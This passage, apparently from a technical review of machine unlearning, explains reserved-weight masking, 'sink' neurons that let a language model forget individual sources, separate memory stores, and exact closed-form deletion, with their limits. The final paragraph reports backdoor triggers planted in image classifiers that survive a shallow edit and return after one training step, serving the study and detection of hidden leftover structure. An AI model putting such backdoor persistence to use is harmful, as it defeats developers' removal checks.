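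Switching the reserved weights off for some of the English text helps with this. Suppose the feature needs a total strength of $F$, the shared weights contribute $a$, and the reserved weights contribute $b$. If the reserved weights are off for a fraction $q$ of English examples, gradient flow on the squared error gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1-q)(F-a-b) + q(F-a), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = (1-q)(F-a-b).$$

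If training on Korean text has already built the whole feature in the reserved weights, then $a = 0$ and $b = F$, and $a$ starts growing at a rate of $qF$, compared with $F$ without the reserved weights. With $q = 0.1$, the shared weights therefore start learning the feature ten times more slowly. But training only settles at $a = F$ and $b = 0$, so with enough English text the shared weights learn the whole feature and the reserved weights lose it.

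In this simple model, early shared features can be confined only for a while, which is the right outcome. Features that English supports move into the shared weights, while features that only Korean supports stay where the developer can delete them. Real networks could fall short of this if training ends before the shared weights have learned the features that English supports. The shared weights may also have adapted to the reserved feature in the meantime, so that some scaffolding influence of the Korean text survives the deletion, even though that text never changed the shared weights directly.

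Masking can also fail if it starts late. In the experiment by Wybitul and colleagues, applying it only during the last 40% of training was not enough to keep biology well separated. Nor can it reverse the changes that the labelled text made to the shared weights before masking began.

### Models built for later deletion

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) extends the idea to millions of separately removable sources. Each layer has a backbone of 500 neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. Each source, such as a Wikipedia article, is assigned a random set of 100 sinks, which are the only sinks active when the model processes it. A fact found in a single article tends to be stored in that article's sinks, because other articles interfere with them much less than with the backbone. To forget the article, the developer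 stops activating its set of sinks.

Ghosal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. When they switched off an article's sinks and used those of the most similar article instead, the model lost the facts that a retrained model could not recall, but kept those that appeared in other articles and those that a retrained model could infer. This result is close to what the counterfactual test requires. By contrast, NPO and gradient ascent reduced knowledge from similar articles about as quickly as knowledge from the target article.

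In another experiment, the sources were 5,000 clusters of web text and the seven Harry Potter books. When the Harry Potter sinks were turned off, the model's loss on the books matched that of a model trained only on the web text, and it relearned the books at nearly the same speed as that model learned them. By comparison, fine-tuning undid NPO's unlearning within ten steps.

The design deliberately leaves shared learning in the backbone. It also restricts only the neurons in the fully connected layers, so training on any source can change the attention weights, which do the copying in induction heads. If early training on a source helped to build shared structure of this kind, switching off that source's sinks would leave the structure in place. This may not matter for one article or seven books, since other text would probably have built the same structure. It could matter for a whole language,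 but Ghosal and colleagues did not test a forget set of that kind.

Permanent deletion is harder than switching sinks off, because each neuron is shared by about 75,000 of the 6 million articles. Setting one article's 100 neurons to zero removes 1.25% of the pool, and after 100 deletions about 72% would be gone. To handle repeated requests, the developer would have to keep the neurons and block access to each article's selection of neurons, which offers little protection if someone else obtains the weights.

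*Models Designed to Forget* (2026) moves the memory of individual examples out of the ordinary weights and into a separate store, where deleting an example's key removes access to that memory. Deletion is almost immediate, but the store grows with the dataset. The evidence for the method comes from attacks that use the model's outputs to infer whether an example was in the training data. The ordinary weights still learn from every example, so deleting a key addresses the example's direct influence but not any scaffolding in those weights.

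### Exact deletion without learned features

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, avoid the problem of scaffolding by using features that no data has influenced. Their image classifier starts with 544 hand-designed filters for edges and colours, which turn each image into a list of numbers $\phi$. Only the final layer depends on the data, and it has an exact formula:

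$$W = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} B, \qquad G = \sum_i \phi_i \phi_i^\top, \qquad B = \sum_i \phi_i y_i^\top$$

Here $y_i$ encodes the correct class of image $i$, and $\lambda$ is a constant that limits the size of the weights. To delete an image, the program subtracts its terms from $G$ and $B$ and solves for $W$ again. Sums do not depend on the order of their terms, so it does not matter when the image arrived.

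The full method also chooses $\lambda$ automatically and labels extra images itself. A deletion could change these choices, so the program calculates how far the scores can move and rechecks only the choices that this movement could change. Across 2,400 deletion requests, the result always matched retraining, up to rounding error. For the final layer alone, the update was 52–70 times faster than retraining, compared with 4–14 times for SISA.

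The classifier was much less accurate than an ordinary trained network in the same study, getting 49% of CIFAR-10 images right compared with 92.7%. Using features from a large pretrained network raised accuracy to 98%, but exact deletion then no longer covered the data used to learn those features. Scaffolding influence could act through the same learned features that make modern networks accurate.

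For ordinary networks, Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no test based only on outputs can show that data has been removed from a model. Given any model, they can build another that produces identical outputs but also contains the old model's features, attached with zero weights. They propose training several models without the forget set, measuring how much a simple classifier can read from each layer, and checking whether the unlearned model falls within their range. A result above the range suggests hidden information, and one below it suggests that unlearning removed too much.

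They demonstrated the problem with image classifiers that an attacker had trained to respond to a hidden trigger, such as a small patch in the picture. Depending on the trigger, the attack succeeded between 77% and nearly 100% of the time. Removing a few directions from the activations of a late layer cut that to between 1.5% and 7.8%, but earlier layers still detected the trigger. When the edit was in the last layer, one training step that included eight triggered images raised the success rate back to 76–100%, while a clean network given the same step stayed at 1–2%. Applying the same layer-by-layer comparison to UNDO's students, or to a language model with its sinks switched off, could detect leftover structure that relearning tests miss.
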